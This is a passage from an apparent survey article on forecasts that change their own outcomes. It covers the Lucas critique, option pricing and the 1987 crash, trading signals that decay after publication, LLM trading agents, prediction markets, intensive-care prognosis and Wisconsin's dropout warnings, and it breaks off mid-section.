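The bank believes the line shows a permanent trade-off. Suppose it values each percentage point of output at 10 and measures the harm from inflation as half its square, so 5% inflation does 12.5 of harm a year. According to the line, cutting inflation to zero would avoid this harm but reduce output by 2.5% every year, a loss of 25. In fact, people would come to expect zero inflation, output would return to normal, and the bank would end up better off by 12.5 a year. Raising inflation doesn't look worthwhile either, since at 5% the added harm from a small increase equals the benefit the line predicts. The bank therefore keeps inflation at 5%, and each year's data fit its belief.

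Game theorists call this situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*. As defined in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993), each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while they all play this way. Players can still be wrong about situations that never arise, including how others would respond to deviations (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999, *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). The central bank is right about what happens when inflation is close to 5% and wrong about how the public would respond to a lasting cut. Its line is also performatively stable, since it is the best fit to the data that the bank's own policy produces.

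Thomas Sargent used this idea in a 1999 book on American inflation. In Sargent's account, a government that keeps re-estimating a Phillips curve from its own data can settle at high inflation. A run of chance events may lead it to doubt the trade-off between inflation and unemployment and bring inflation down, but the old belief can return. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, cite Sargent's analysis to warn that even admirers of the US Federal Reserve can't rule out a return to inflationary policies.

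Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, compare the two kinds of mistake. In Lucas's examples, a false belief leads policymakers to try something new, and the results show that it was wrong. In a bad self-confirming equilibrium, the false belief leads to actions that never produce evidence against it, and players escape only if they experiment enough with other actions. Lenders in world A are stuck in the same way. They never lend to the flagged banks, so they never see how few of them would fail if they had credit.

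### Models built on preferences and technology

Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions behind a relationship. The modeler starts with things that policy is unlikely to change, such as how easily firms can store their goods or how willing people are to work more this year and less next year. The modeler then works out what people would choose under each policy rule. Economists call such models *structural* and usually describe the fixed parts as preferences and technology.

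A change in expectations can make a policy stronger as well as weaker. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment, which governments can use to stimulate the economy in a slump. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of tax changes on investment by assuming that firms treated every change as permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end have an extra reason to buy equipment before it does. Lucas calculated the best choice for firms that expect the credit to be absent for five years on average and then to last for about one. Introducing the credit increased how much equipment they wanted by about 4.5 times as much as it would have if they had thought it permanent. Lucas expected realistic delays to reduce this ratio somewhat, but still thought the true effect could be several times the original estimate.

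The remedy works only if people understand the policy. Lucas thought economists could forecast the response to a stable and well-understood rule, but not to a series of unannounced decisions. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

Many central banks and researchers now use structural models called *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models. These describe how households and firms plan ahead in an economy subject to random shocks, and how their plans fit together.

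Preferences and technology may change too. Lucas acknowledged that technological progress alters how firms produce, whatever the policy. The problem is more serious if the policy itself changes parameters that the model treats as fixed. For example, many structural models include a fixed cost or delay for changing prices. A restaurant might print a new menu once a year when inflation is 2%, but it couldn't wait that long at 50%. A government that relied on a price delay estimated at low inflation could then make much the same mistake as one that relied on the old Phillips curve.

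*All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique*, a 2015 post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, objects that Lucas and his followers used the critique to turn macroeconomics into a narrow branch of microeconomics. It suggests a more modest response to unstable parameters: publishing a range of forecasts that shows how the outcome would vary if the parameters changed. A range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single number, though economists would still need some idea of how far the parameters might move.

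Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon with showing that the Lucas critique also applies to the proposed remedy, Lucas and Sargent's way of evaluating policy. Leeper and Zha explain that the usual analysis treats a new rule as a surprise that will never happen again. It assumes that people who thought a change was impossible see it happen and then immediately believe that no further change is possible.

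Suppose instead that people in the small model had always seen a 10% chance that the bank would choose 5% inflation in the coming year instead of 2%. They would have expected inflation of 2.3%, and output would have been 0.15% below normal whenever inflation was 2%. The data from before the change would already reflect what people thought about the new policy.

### How much policy can change before people notice

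If people know that policy can change, the practical problem is how large a change must be before they revise their beliefs. Leeper and Zha study this in a model where the money supply grows under one of two policies, slow or fast. The public knows both policies but sees only the growth of money, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate which policy is in force. Leeper and Zha separate an intervention's *direct effect*, which it would have if these beliefs stayed fixed, from its *expectations-formation effect*, which comes from changing them. Lucas was concerned with the expectations-formation effect.

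Leeper and Zha simulated several interventions over four years. In the first three rows below, money grows by about 3% a year under the slow policy and 13% under the fast one. In the last row, the rates are 6.4% and 9.4%, taken from two groups of periods in US history. Each row gives the effect on output after four years, measured in standard deviations of the usual direct effect.

| Intervention under the slow policy | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
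|---|---|---|
| Small monthly boost for four years | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| Half that boost for four years | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Very large boost for four months | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Small monthly boost for four years, policies more alike | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The very large boost adds up to the same total as the small one in the first row. It quickly convinced people that policy had changed, but they changed their minds back when it ended. The small, sustained boost persuaded them slowly, but by the end they thought there was only a 4% chance that the slow policy was still in force, and this change in beliefs cancelled the whole gain in output. When the two policies were more alike, the same boost hardly affected beliefs.

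Leeper and Zha call an intervention *modest* if its direct effect is well below two standard deviations. They applied this test to a statistical model of the US economy, estimated from data for 1959 to 1998. Holding the Federal Reserve's main interest rate at 8.20% for four years from September 1990 would have had a direct effect on output of about seven standard deviations. This is far from modest, so the model's forecasts would be a poor guide to such a policy.

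A brief tightening in late 1990 would have been modest, with all its direct effects below 1.5 standard deviations, but it could still have had substantial consequences. It would have raised the interest rate to 8.70% in October and 8.95% for the next three months, while the actual rate fell to 6.91% by January. Compared with the actual path, the tightening raised the forecast chance of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%, and the chance that inflation would stay below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%.

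These results suggest that a relationship estimated under one policy can guide many ordinary decisions within that policy. But the test for modesty assumes that people start firmly convinced that the old policy is in force, and Leeper and Zha acknowledge that it can miss large changes in expectations when people are less sure. It can also raise false alarms. The very large four-month boost moved prices by more than five standard deviations, but changed beliefs had almost no effect on prices after four years.

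Another way to assess the critique is to check whether estimated relationships shifted when policy did. Leeper and Zha compared estimates from four overlapping periods, including one that ended in September 1979, just before the Federal Reserve changed how it controlled the money supply. The economy responded to policy surprises in broadly the same way in all four. Keynesian economists who looked for such shifts generally concluded that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other causes.

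Failing to find a shift is weak evidence that none occurred, because economic data are noisy and policies rarely change. In the small model, the move from 2% to 5% inflation lowers the fitted line by 1.5 percentage points. Suppose other influences make yearly output vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and an analyst has ten years of data under each policy. The standard error of the estimated shift would be at least 2 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.9. A shift of 1.5 would then usually fall short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors, even though it wipes out the entire gain the bank hoped for. Leeper and Zha also allow that US policy may have changed by too little for their data to show it.

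### Combining several past policy surprises

Economists also want to compare policy rules that differ more. A method from Christopher Sims and Tao Zha simulates a new rule by adding whatever policy surprise makes the rule hold in each period. But people in the simulation keep expecting the old rule, so they never respond to the new one in advance.

In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) solve this problem by combining the effects of several past policy surprises, including news about future policy, and applying them all at the start. If the combination leads people to expect the same path of interest rates as the new rule would, they should respond as if the rule were in force.

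Suppose an oil shock raises inflation by 2 points this year, and the central bank's usual response is to raise interest rates by 1 point this year and 0.5 next year. An economist wants to know what would have happened if rates had stayed the same. Past data show the effects of two kinds of surprise:

| Surprise | Rate this year | Rate next year | Inflation this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | +1 | 0 | −0.4 |
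| Lasting | +1 | +1 | −1.0 |

Adding half of one surprise to half of the other gives the bank's usual response of 1 point and then 0.5. Reversing both halves cancels that response and adds 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 points to this year's inflation, making it 2.7%. Here and in the next step, inflation is measured relative to its level without the oil shock. If the economist used only brief surprises, one each year, the first would add 0.4 points and give 2.4%, which is too low because people would still expect higher rates next year.

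McKay and Wolf prove that with enough kinds of policy surprise, an economist can work out the effects of a new rule without knowing the preferences and technology behind people's decisions. In practice only a few kinds are available, so they choose the combination that comes closest to the new rule. They tried the method on a shock to investment, using two published series of US monetary policy surprises, one that affected interest rates briefly and one that affected them more gradually. They closely matched several quite different rules, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but they couldn't closely match a rule that holds interest rates fixed.

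The proof assumes that policy affects people only through the path they expect for interest rates, or for whatever instrument policymakers use. This fails if, for example, people treat a rise in rates as a sign that the central bank knows something they don't. The proof also assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the shock. For this reason, McKay and Wolf consider the method poorly suited to changes in the inflation target, so it wouldn't help the central bank that wants to raise its target from 2% to 5%.

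Economists still use simulations based on repeated surprises for modest interventions over short periods. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) used one in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* to find the best path for US interest rates in 2006 and 2007. The path required large surprises in several consecutive quarters, and they concede that it is hard to believe people would keep being surprised.

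### Learned models under a new policy

Machine-learning models trained on past data have the same weakness as the old forecasting models. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, measured it in eight simulated economies, the largest a 230-variable model from the European Central Bank. Each economy is a DSGE model, so Xu could calculate what would happen under a new policy. Xu trained five kinds of model, from a simple linear one to transformers (the type of neural network behind large language models), to predict the economy's next state from its current state and the next shocks.

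In the four main economies, the errors on new data from the old policy were about 0.004 to 0.08, relative to each variable's usual standard deviation. Xu then changed the policy. The table compares the transformer's errors in seven of the economies when it was trained only on data from the old policy and when it was trained on the same amount of simulated data from a wide range of policies and shocks.

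| Simulated economy | Change in policy | Trained on old policy | Trained on wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy | Higher government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Job search | Higher unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Climate | Carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| New firms | Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Sticky prices | Stronger response to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two countries | Response to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
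| ECB model | Stronger response to inflation | 0.16 | 0.25 |

After training on the old policy, the linear model also failed in the first four economies, with errors from 0.69 to 18.88. The wider training reduced errors in these economies by factors of about 9 to 670 across the five kinds of model. In the last three economies, the errors were already small, and the wider training helped the transformer little or not at all.

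Xu attributes the difference to whether the new policy moves the economy into conditions that were rare or absent in the training data. Higher unemployment benefits, for example, raise the normal level of unemployment, while a stronger response to inflation mostly keeps the economy closer to its usual state. Policy rules changed in all seven economies, and the simulated people adjusted their decisions in response, so the largest errors probably come more from unfamiliar conditions than from changed behaviour alone.

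The benchmark gives structural models an advantage they wouldn't have in a real economy, because the structural model that generated the wider training data was also the true model of the benchmark's economy. The wider data covered the policies that Xu later tested, and Xu did not compare it with equally varied data from another source. When shocks were extreme, even a version of the correct model simplified to treat all effects as proportional had larger errors than a basic neural network (about 0.80 against 0.37). Xu warns that if the structural model is wrong, its simulated data could be confidently wrong, and users would be relying on that data where they have no real data to check it.

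## Pricing models and trading signals in financial markets

Most financial forecasts are about prices, and traders who act on a forecast change prices. Markets therefore offer examples of both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. Price records also go back to long before some of the concepts existed, so researchers can check how well a concept would have predicted prices before anyone used it.

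### Soros's reflexivity

The investor George Soros popularised the word "reflexivity" in finance with a 1987 book, *The Alchemy of Finance*. Soros starts from the idea that people always have a partial and distorted view of the situations they take part in. They try to understand a situation, which Soros calls the cognitive function of thinking, and also to change it, which he calls the participating or manipulative function. If y is people's view and x is the situation, then

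y = f(x) and x = φ(y)

When both functions operate at once, the view and the situation each depend on the other. A pair of equations describing this may well have a fixed point, but Soros doubts that markets settle there. He thinks a mistaken view can reinforce itself until it is so far from reality that the process reverses.

Soros gives the example of the boom in American conglomerates in the late 1960s. Suppose a company has 10 million shares at $20 each and earns $10 million a year, or $1 per share. It issues 5 million new shares to buy another company that also earns $10 million. The merged company earns $20 million on 15 million shares, or $1.33 per share, although neither business has improved. If investors mistake this for growth and still pay 20 times earnings, the share price rises to about $26.67, and the company can issue fewer new shares for its next purchase. The boom lasts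 only as long as investors keep paying the high multiple.

The general claim that beliefs and markets influence each other is hard to test, because it fits a boom, a crash or a quiet year equally well. Soros recorded his predictions and trades in a diary from 1985, but an investor can make money through skill or luck whether or not the theory is true. Claims about a particular case are easier to test. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, writes an outcome O as a function of its underlying causes X, a public price p and chance. The price is reflexive if changing p while holding X fixed would change O. For the conglomerates, a researcher could check whether companies with high share prices bought more businesses than similar companies with low ones.

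### What the Black–Scholes formula claims

The best-known financial concept that may have become true because people acted on it is a formula for pricing options. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes derived the formula with Robert Merton's help and published it in 1973. A call option gives its owner the right to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike price, and a put option gives its owner the right to sell at a strike price.

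In a simplified example, a share costs $100 and will be worth either $110 or $90 in a month, and borrowing is free. A call option to buy the share for $100 at that time will pay either $10 or nothing. A trader can get the same result by borrowing $45, adding $5 and buying half a share. If the share rises, the half share is worth $55, which leaves $10 after the trader repays the loan. If it falls, the half share is worth $45, which only covers the loan. The option should therefore cost $5. If it cost $7, a trader could sell it, buy half a share with $5 of the proceeds and a $45 loan, and keep $2 without risk.

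This calculation depends on how far the share might move, but not on the chance that it will rise. If the two possible prices were $120 and $80, the option would be worth $10.

The real formula extends this argument to a share whose price moves continuously, so the trader has to keep adjusting the holding. For a call on a share that pays no dividends, it is

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rt)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)t] / (σ√t) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√t

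Here S is the share price, K the strike price, r the interest rate on a riskless loan and t the time left in years. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. The volatility σ measures how much the share's price fluctuates over a year and is the only input that traders can't look up. When the strike price equals the share price and interest is negligible, the formula gives a price of about 0.4·S·σ·√t. A three-month call on a $100 share with 20% volatility is therefore worth about $4.

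Traders can also enter an option's market price and solve for σ, which gives the option's *implied volatility*. Researchers use it to test two things:

- **Level.** Implied volatility should be close to the volatility that the share actually shows.
- **Shape.** Volatility belongs to the share, so options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility at every strike price. A graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line.

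### How traders used the formula

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, just before the Black–Scholes formula appeared in print. One trader had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the opening day, and found that calls were selling for 30–40% above those prices. He first thought the model was a joke. Scholes persuaded him it was right, and he asked his firm for more money to sell the overpriced options.

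MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, traces how closely option prices fitted the Black-Scholes formula. Black and Scholes first tested it on the small, informal options market in New York and found only an approximate fit. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices in Chicago fitted even less well. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences between Chicago prices and the formula's were too small to matter economically.

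MacKenzie thinks traders helped close the gap between market prices and the Black-Scholes formula's prices. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find options on the same share with different implied volatilities. They bought the option with the lower implied volatility and sold the one with the higher. Buying raised the first option's price and selling lowered the second's, so the two implied volatilities moved closer together. This helped the formula pass the test of whether options on the same share had the same implied volatility.

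The formula also changed the conditions in which people traded. It assumes that traders can borrow freely to buy shares, but US rules restricted such borrowing in 1973. Regulators later let professional options dealers borrow the full cost of the shares they held as a hedge, if the holding was close to the amount the formula gave. The exchange's lawyer recalled that the formula had freed options from their association with gambling. That helped the exchange grow, and a large, busy market is closer to the one the formula assumes.

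MacKenzie uses the term *Barnesian performativity*, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, for cases where people's use of an economic model makes the economy more like the model. This is a stronger claim than saying that people use a model or that their use has some effect. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argue that option pricing theory succeeded because markets changed and traders used it, not because it had discovered existing price patterns.

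### The crash of 1987

MacKenzie uses *counterperformativity* to describe cases where using a model makes the economy less like the model. His main example is portfolio insurance, a strategy that the economist Hayne Leland devised in 1976. A put option protects an investor against a fall in share prices, but it is expensive. Leland realised that investors could imitate a put by following the reasoning behind the option-pricing formula, which meant selling more shares as prices fell.

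Suppose the strategy requires a fund to hold 70 shares when the price is $100, 50 when it is $95 and 30 when it is $90. If one small fund sells 20 shares at $95, the price will barely move. But if large funds all sell at $95, they may push the price down to $90, where they all have to sell again. The formula assumes that each price change is independent of the last, but here each fall helps cause the next.

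On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 20%, and the futures contracts that portfolio insurers mainly used fell by 29%. Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein calculated that, under the formula's assumptions, the fall in futures had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. Nobody knows how much of the crash portfolio insurance caused, or therefore how far the formula's users undermined it. But since the crash, the implied volatilities of options on the index have no longer formed a flat line across strike prices. Puts with low strike prices, which pay out in a crash, now have higher implied volatilities than other options.

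Traders still use the Black-Scholes formula, but they enter a different volatility for each strike price. Implied volatility has become a convenient unit for quoting option prices, even though a share should have only one volatility under the theory behind the formula.

The economist Nicolas Brisset argued in *Economics Is Not Always Performative* (2016) that an account like MacKenzie's needs to explain why some theories lead people to behave as the theory describes and others don't. In his view, a theory can do this only if it becomes a convention. It has to give people something definite to act on, acting on it has to make sense when others do so too, and it has to fit the conventions they already follow. Quoting prices in implied volatility meets these conditions, since it is useful as long as other traders understand it. Pricing along the flat line does not, because a trader who sells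 crash protection too cheaply will lose money in a crash even if every other trader does the same.

### Option prices before the formula existed

If traders made the formula true, it should fit poorly in markets where nobody had heard of it. Three studies have compared old option prices with those the formula gives. Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, used price ranges that New York brokers published from 1873 to 1875 for one-month options on 17 shares. Moore and Juh (2006), in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes*, used warrant prices and one broker's quotes for call options in Johannesburg between 1908 and 1922. Warrants are long-lasting call options, usually issued by the company itself.

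*Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton* (Chambers and Saleuddin, 2019) uses records of actual trades. John Maynard Keynes speculated in metals, and his papers list what he paid for options on copper and tin. In February 1922, for example, he paid £1.375 a ton for the right to buy 50 tons of copper in three months at £58.50 a ton. Under the rough version of the formula, this price implies a volatility of about 12%. Implied volatility averaged 11.6% across all the copper options in the sample, while the metal's actual volatility was 12.4%. For tin, implied volatility averaged 18.1% and actual volatility was 13.9%.

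The table gives average pricing errors as Chambers and Saleuddin calculated them, partly from the other researchers' figures:

| Study | Market | Period | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixon | US share options | 1873–75 | 50% |
| Moore and Juh | Johannesburg calls | 1908–11 | 32% |
| Moore and Juh | Johannesburg warrants | 1908–22 | 37% |
| Chambers and Saleuddin | London copper and tin options | 1921–31 | 15% |
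| Mixon | US share options | 2001–04 | 12% |

The notes to these figures describe them as percentages of the theoretical price, but the figures match the accompanying price ratios only if they are percentages of the traded price. An overpricing error of 50% therefore means that options traded at about twice the price given by the formula. Most of the errors were overpricing.

The old prices already reflected the formula's main idea, that options on more volatile assets should cost more. Mixon found that shares' ranking by implied volatility closely matched their ranking by actual volatility, and that the match was almost as close in the 1870s as in 2001–04. Moore and Juh conclude that investors had an "intuitive grasp" of what determines an option's price. In 1877 a London broker, Charles Castelli, explained in a booklet that sellers asked more for options on shares whose prices fluctuated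 violently. MacKenzie and Millo are therefore wrong if they mean that the theory described no existing pattern in prices.

The evidence on the level of prices is more mixed. In the 1870s, implied volatility averaged 49.7%, twice the actual volatility of 24.7%. In 2001–04 the figures were 43.1% and 37.8%. To find out when the gap narrowed, Mixon followed options on McDonald's from 1971 to 1990. The gap averaged 16.2 percentage points before the Chicago exchange opened and 1.2 points afterwards, with no clear narrowing beforehand. Mixon attributes the change mostly to the exchange. But some traders there used the formula from the first day, so the timing doesn't show whether the exchange or the formula narrowed the gap, and the data cover only one company.

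The London metal market is a better comparison, because its option prices came close to modern accuracy without the formula. It didn't have an options exchange either, since dealers probably sold the options privately. Chambers and Saleuddin suggest that prices were fair because several dealers competed and traders could easily sell metal they didn't yet own. In the New York market of the 1870s, by contrast, small speculators could buy options but not sell them, so they couldn't profit from overpricing.

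These London results come from a single wealthy and well-informed client, and other buyers may have paid more. They also cover only options whose strike price equalled the current price of the metal, so they can't show whether implied volatility was the same at every strike price. Mixon's data cover a range of strike prices, and in them implied volatility sometimes rose with the strike price and sometimes fell.

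The flat line is therefore the part of the fit that traders most plausibly produced. It became a reasonable description after they began to trade on departures from it, and it vanished in 1987. Even between those points it was only approximate. Mixon notes that the slope for individual shares still changed direction in the 1970s and 1980s. The link between volatility and price predates the formula. The fall in American option prices after 1973 probably had several causes, including the formula, the exchange and more competition among sellers.

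### What happens to trading signals after publication

Options traders acted on the formula and brought prices closer to it. But when a signal predicts which shares will do well, acting on it usually makes the signal less accurate. Suppose a share will be worth $110 in a year, and similar shares return 10% a year. Its fair price is $100, but it sells for $98 because investors have overlooked something, so it will return about 12%. If a researcher publishes a signal that identifies such shares, investors buy them until the price reaches $100, and later buyers earn only 10%. While the price is rising, however, the signal seems to work especially well, because anyone who already owns the share makes an extra 2%.

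McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 such signals from 80 earlier studies. For each signal, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that it favoured most and betting against the fifth that it favoured least. They then compared three periods:

| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| The original study's data | 0.582% |
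| After those data ended, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

When they compared each signal with its own earlier record, returns were 26% lower in the middle period and 58% lower after publication.

The middle period lasted a little under five years on average. Its data were new, so any signal that had worked only by luck in the original data should already have stopped working, but few investors had heard of the signals yet. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at most 26 points of the decline to luck and the search for impressive results, and the other 32 points to investors who learned of the signal from the publication and traded on it. The 32 points are a minimum, because some investors read early drafts and traded sooner.

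Other evidence fits this reading. After publication, people traded the relevant shares more and bet more heavily against those with low predicted returns. Returns also fell less where trading was costly or risky. But the 32 points measure the effect of publication only if nothing else reduced returns at the same time. McLean and Pontiff still found the decline after allowing for general changes over time.

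*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compares published trading signals with signals that didn't come from journals. The researchers generated about 29,000 accounting ratios by computer and selected those that had predicted returns in the same periods as the published signals. After those periods, the published signals kept 53% of their original returns and the computer-generated signals kept 51%. If publication were the main cause of the decline, the computer-generated signals should have kept much more of their returns.

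This is a serious objection, but it doesn't rule out an effect of publication. Many of the computer's ratios measured the same things as published signals, such as how much a company invests, so investors who traded on the published versions would have weakened both. The computer's signals may also have owed more to luck than the published ones did, in which case similar declines could have different causes.

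Cheaper trading is another possible cause of the decline in signals' returns. LeCompte's *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade* summarises a 2024 study in which Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues examined 204 signals from 1956 to 2021. They associated 61% of the decline with shares becoming easier to trade, especially after American exchanges began to quote prices in cents instead of larger fractions of a dollar. Publication had a smaller role. The two may also work together, since investors who learn of a signal can exploit it more fully when trading costs little.

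Ivković and Zekhnini (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence that investors learn from publication. In *Publication Effect*, they studied 34 signals based on company accounts and found when each company released the relevant figures. Before a signal was public knowledge, share prices drifted in the predicted direction for months after the release. Once it was public, most of the movement came within a few days of the release. A signal that had worked only by luck shouldn't produce a faster reaction. However, investors may have become quicker at processing accounts for other reasons during the same years, which could explain part of the change.

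Ivković and Zekhnini also found that the signals predicted companies' later earnings about equally well before and after publication. So the same signal can be adoption-independent for one outcome and self-defeating for another. Investors can still use it to identify companies whose earnings will surprise the market, but they no longer have months to profit from it.

### Trading by similar AI systems

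If many investors use similar AI systems, they may find the same signals and exhaust them sooner. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model this process. *Alpha* is the return an investor earns beyond the normal reward for the risks taken. In their model, the time it takes a signal to lose half its strength is

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

where θ is the rate at which the signal would fade anyway and δ is the extra rate due to AI trading. The extra rate grows with the share of investors who use AI and with how similar their systems' predictions are.

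Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months without AI. They assume that 70% of institutions use AI and set the similarity of its predictions at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The half-life then falls to 18 months, which implies that δ is about 0.027. After three years, a signal would keep a quarter of its strength, compared with about 65% without AI. If the predictions were half as similar and nothing else changed, the half-life would be about 27 months.

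These figures follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure how fast real signals now fade. Meng and Chen also report that simulated institutional portfolios, with settings based on patterns in real filings, became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024. The model shows how similar systems could shorten a signal's life, but not whether they have done so.

The model also assumes that AI systems find real signals, but tests of general-purpose language models provide little evidence that they do. *Beta* is the part of a return that comes from moving with the market, and *alpha* is the return beyond that. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports on six trading agents that used public prices and headlines. Some beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but none had a statistically significant alpha, and a simple rule that followed market trends made more money than any of them.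 The shares they bought did no better than randomly chosen shares from the same industries. Agents with private data or a tested signal might do better.

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested language models on trades around companies' earnings announcements. Most agents simply bought. One small model bought before at least 589 of 598 announcements, so it earned about what always buying would have earned. No agent did significantly better than the comparison strategies. Before the researchers corrected for the number of tests, four of 34 versions seemed to have an edge, and all four had access to the company's identity. Models may have memorized what happened to a named company's shares from their training data. A good score on past data can therefore reflect memorization, even if the concept is wrong and nobody has acted on it.

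### Prediction-market prices as signals

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 60 cents is then a public forecast that the event has roughly a 60% chance of happening. Nechepurenko argues that such prices can change events by giving people a shared number to act on. For example, donors may abandon a candidate whose price has collapsed because they expect other donors to do the same.

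Nechepurenko expects a price change to influence people more if it lasts, if traders agree about its direction and if many of them take part. The paper multiplies measures of these three things to get a Signal Credibility Index, and applies it to price changes in Donald Trump's contract on the platform Polymarket in 2024:

| Event | Change at once | Change after four hours | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
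| Debate between Biden and Trump | +11.1 points | +2.0 points | 0.15 |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump | +10.9 points | +10.9 points | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 points | −2.0 points | 0.22 |

The price changes are real data, but the index is partly guesswork, because Nechepurenko had no figures for how concentrated the trading was and judged the agreement among traders qualitatively. The index also leaves out what donors, journalists or voters did, so a high value predicts influence rather than measuring it.

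Nechepurenko also cites a comparison of platforms during the 2024 election, in which the most visible platform made the least accurate forecasts. If people respond to the price they see most often, an inaccurate price could have more influence than an accurate one. To measure that influence, researchers would need records of how people responded to price changes unrelated to election news, such as those caused by one trader's unusually large order.

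## Forecasts acted on in medicine, schools, elections and public health

Researchers can use old price records to check how option prices behaved before anyone used the Black–Scholes formula. Intensive care has no comparable records, because doctors routinely act on their forecasts. In medicine, education and politics, researchers usually have to estimate what would have happened if people had ignored a forecast, and some of their methods are much more reliable than others.

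### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

When doctors restart a patient's heart, the patient often remains in a coma because the brain has gone without oxygen. Doctors use examinations, brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical activity to judge the chance of recovery. If the outlook seems poor, they and the family may agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm the forecast, as it does for Mertens's imaginary patients Avery and Blake.

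Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. They studied 2,391 comatose adults treated at one centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 were brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died in ways that leave their chances of recovery uncertain. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of them because they expected severe brain damage, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The team counted the 564 as uncertain because doctors may have held back some treatments, such as dialysis, from patients they expected to do badly.

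Half of the withdrawals of life support for expected brain damage happened within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. The patients who recovered took a median of 47 hours to wake up, and a quarter of them took more than 91 hours. Many patients therefore lost life support at a point when some eventual survivors were still unconscious.

The researchers asked 38 international experts to review the 1,431 deaths, with three or four experts assigned to each. Each expert saw the patient's records and separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

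| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it this high | All the experts thought it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 patients (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31.0%) | 70 patients (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14.2%) | 18 patients (1.3%) |

The median estimated chance of recovery in the study was below 1%, so these figures don't mean that 913 patients would have recovered. If 100 patients each have a 2% chance of recovery, about two will recover. Even so, a hospital that counts all these deaths as proof that the condition is hopeless will make its future forecasts too pessimistic.

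The experts' estimates may be too low, because the experts knew that the patients had died and had trained without seeing what happens when treatment continues. As a check, the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put any of these patients' chances at 25% or lower. That is reassuring, but patients who clearly recovered may have been easier to judge than those who were taken off life support. Without the experts' judgement, the records show only that between 26% and 86% of all the patients could have recovered.

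Better evidence could come from places where, for legal or cultural reasons, doctors rarely withdraw life support. Researchers have studied prognosis in such places, including in a Korean hospital network. But Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors there may still treat a patient less intensively if they expect a bad outcome, so these records may contain a weaker version of the same problem.

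A family may reasonably withdraw life support because they believe the patient wouldn't have wanted months of intensive care for a 5% chance of waking up. But they need to know that the chance is 5% and not zero.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System. It used more than 40 facts about each student and their school, such as test scores, family income and school size, to predict whether the student would finish high school on time. Staff could log on to see each student's score and risk label (low, moderate or high). The department advised schools to help high-risk students first but didn't require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response.

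Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 students who had received risk scores in eighth grade, at around age 13. The scores ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk.

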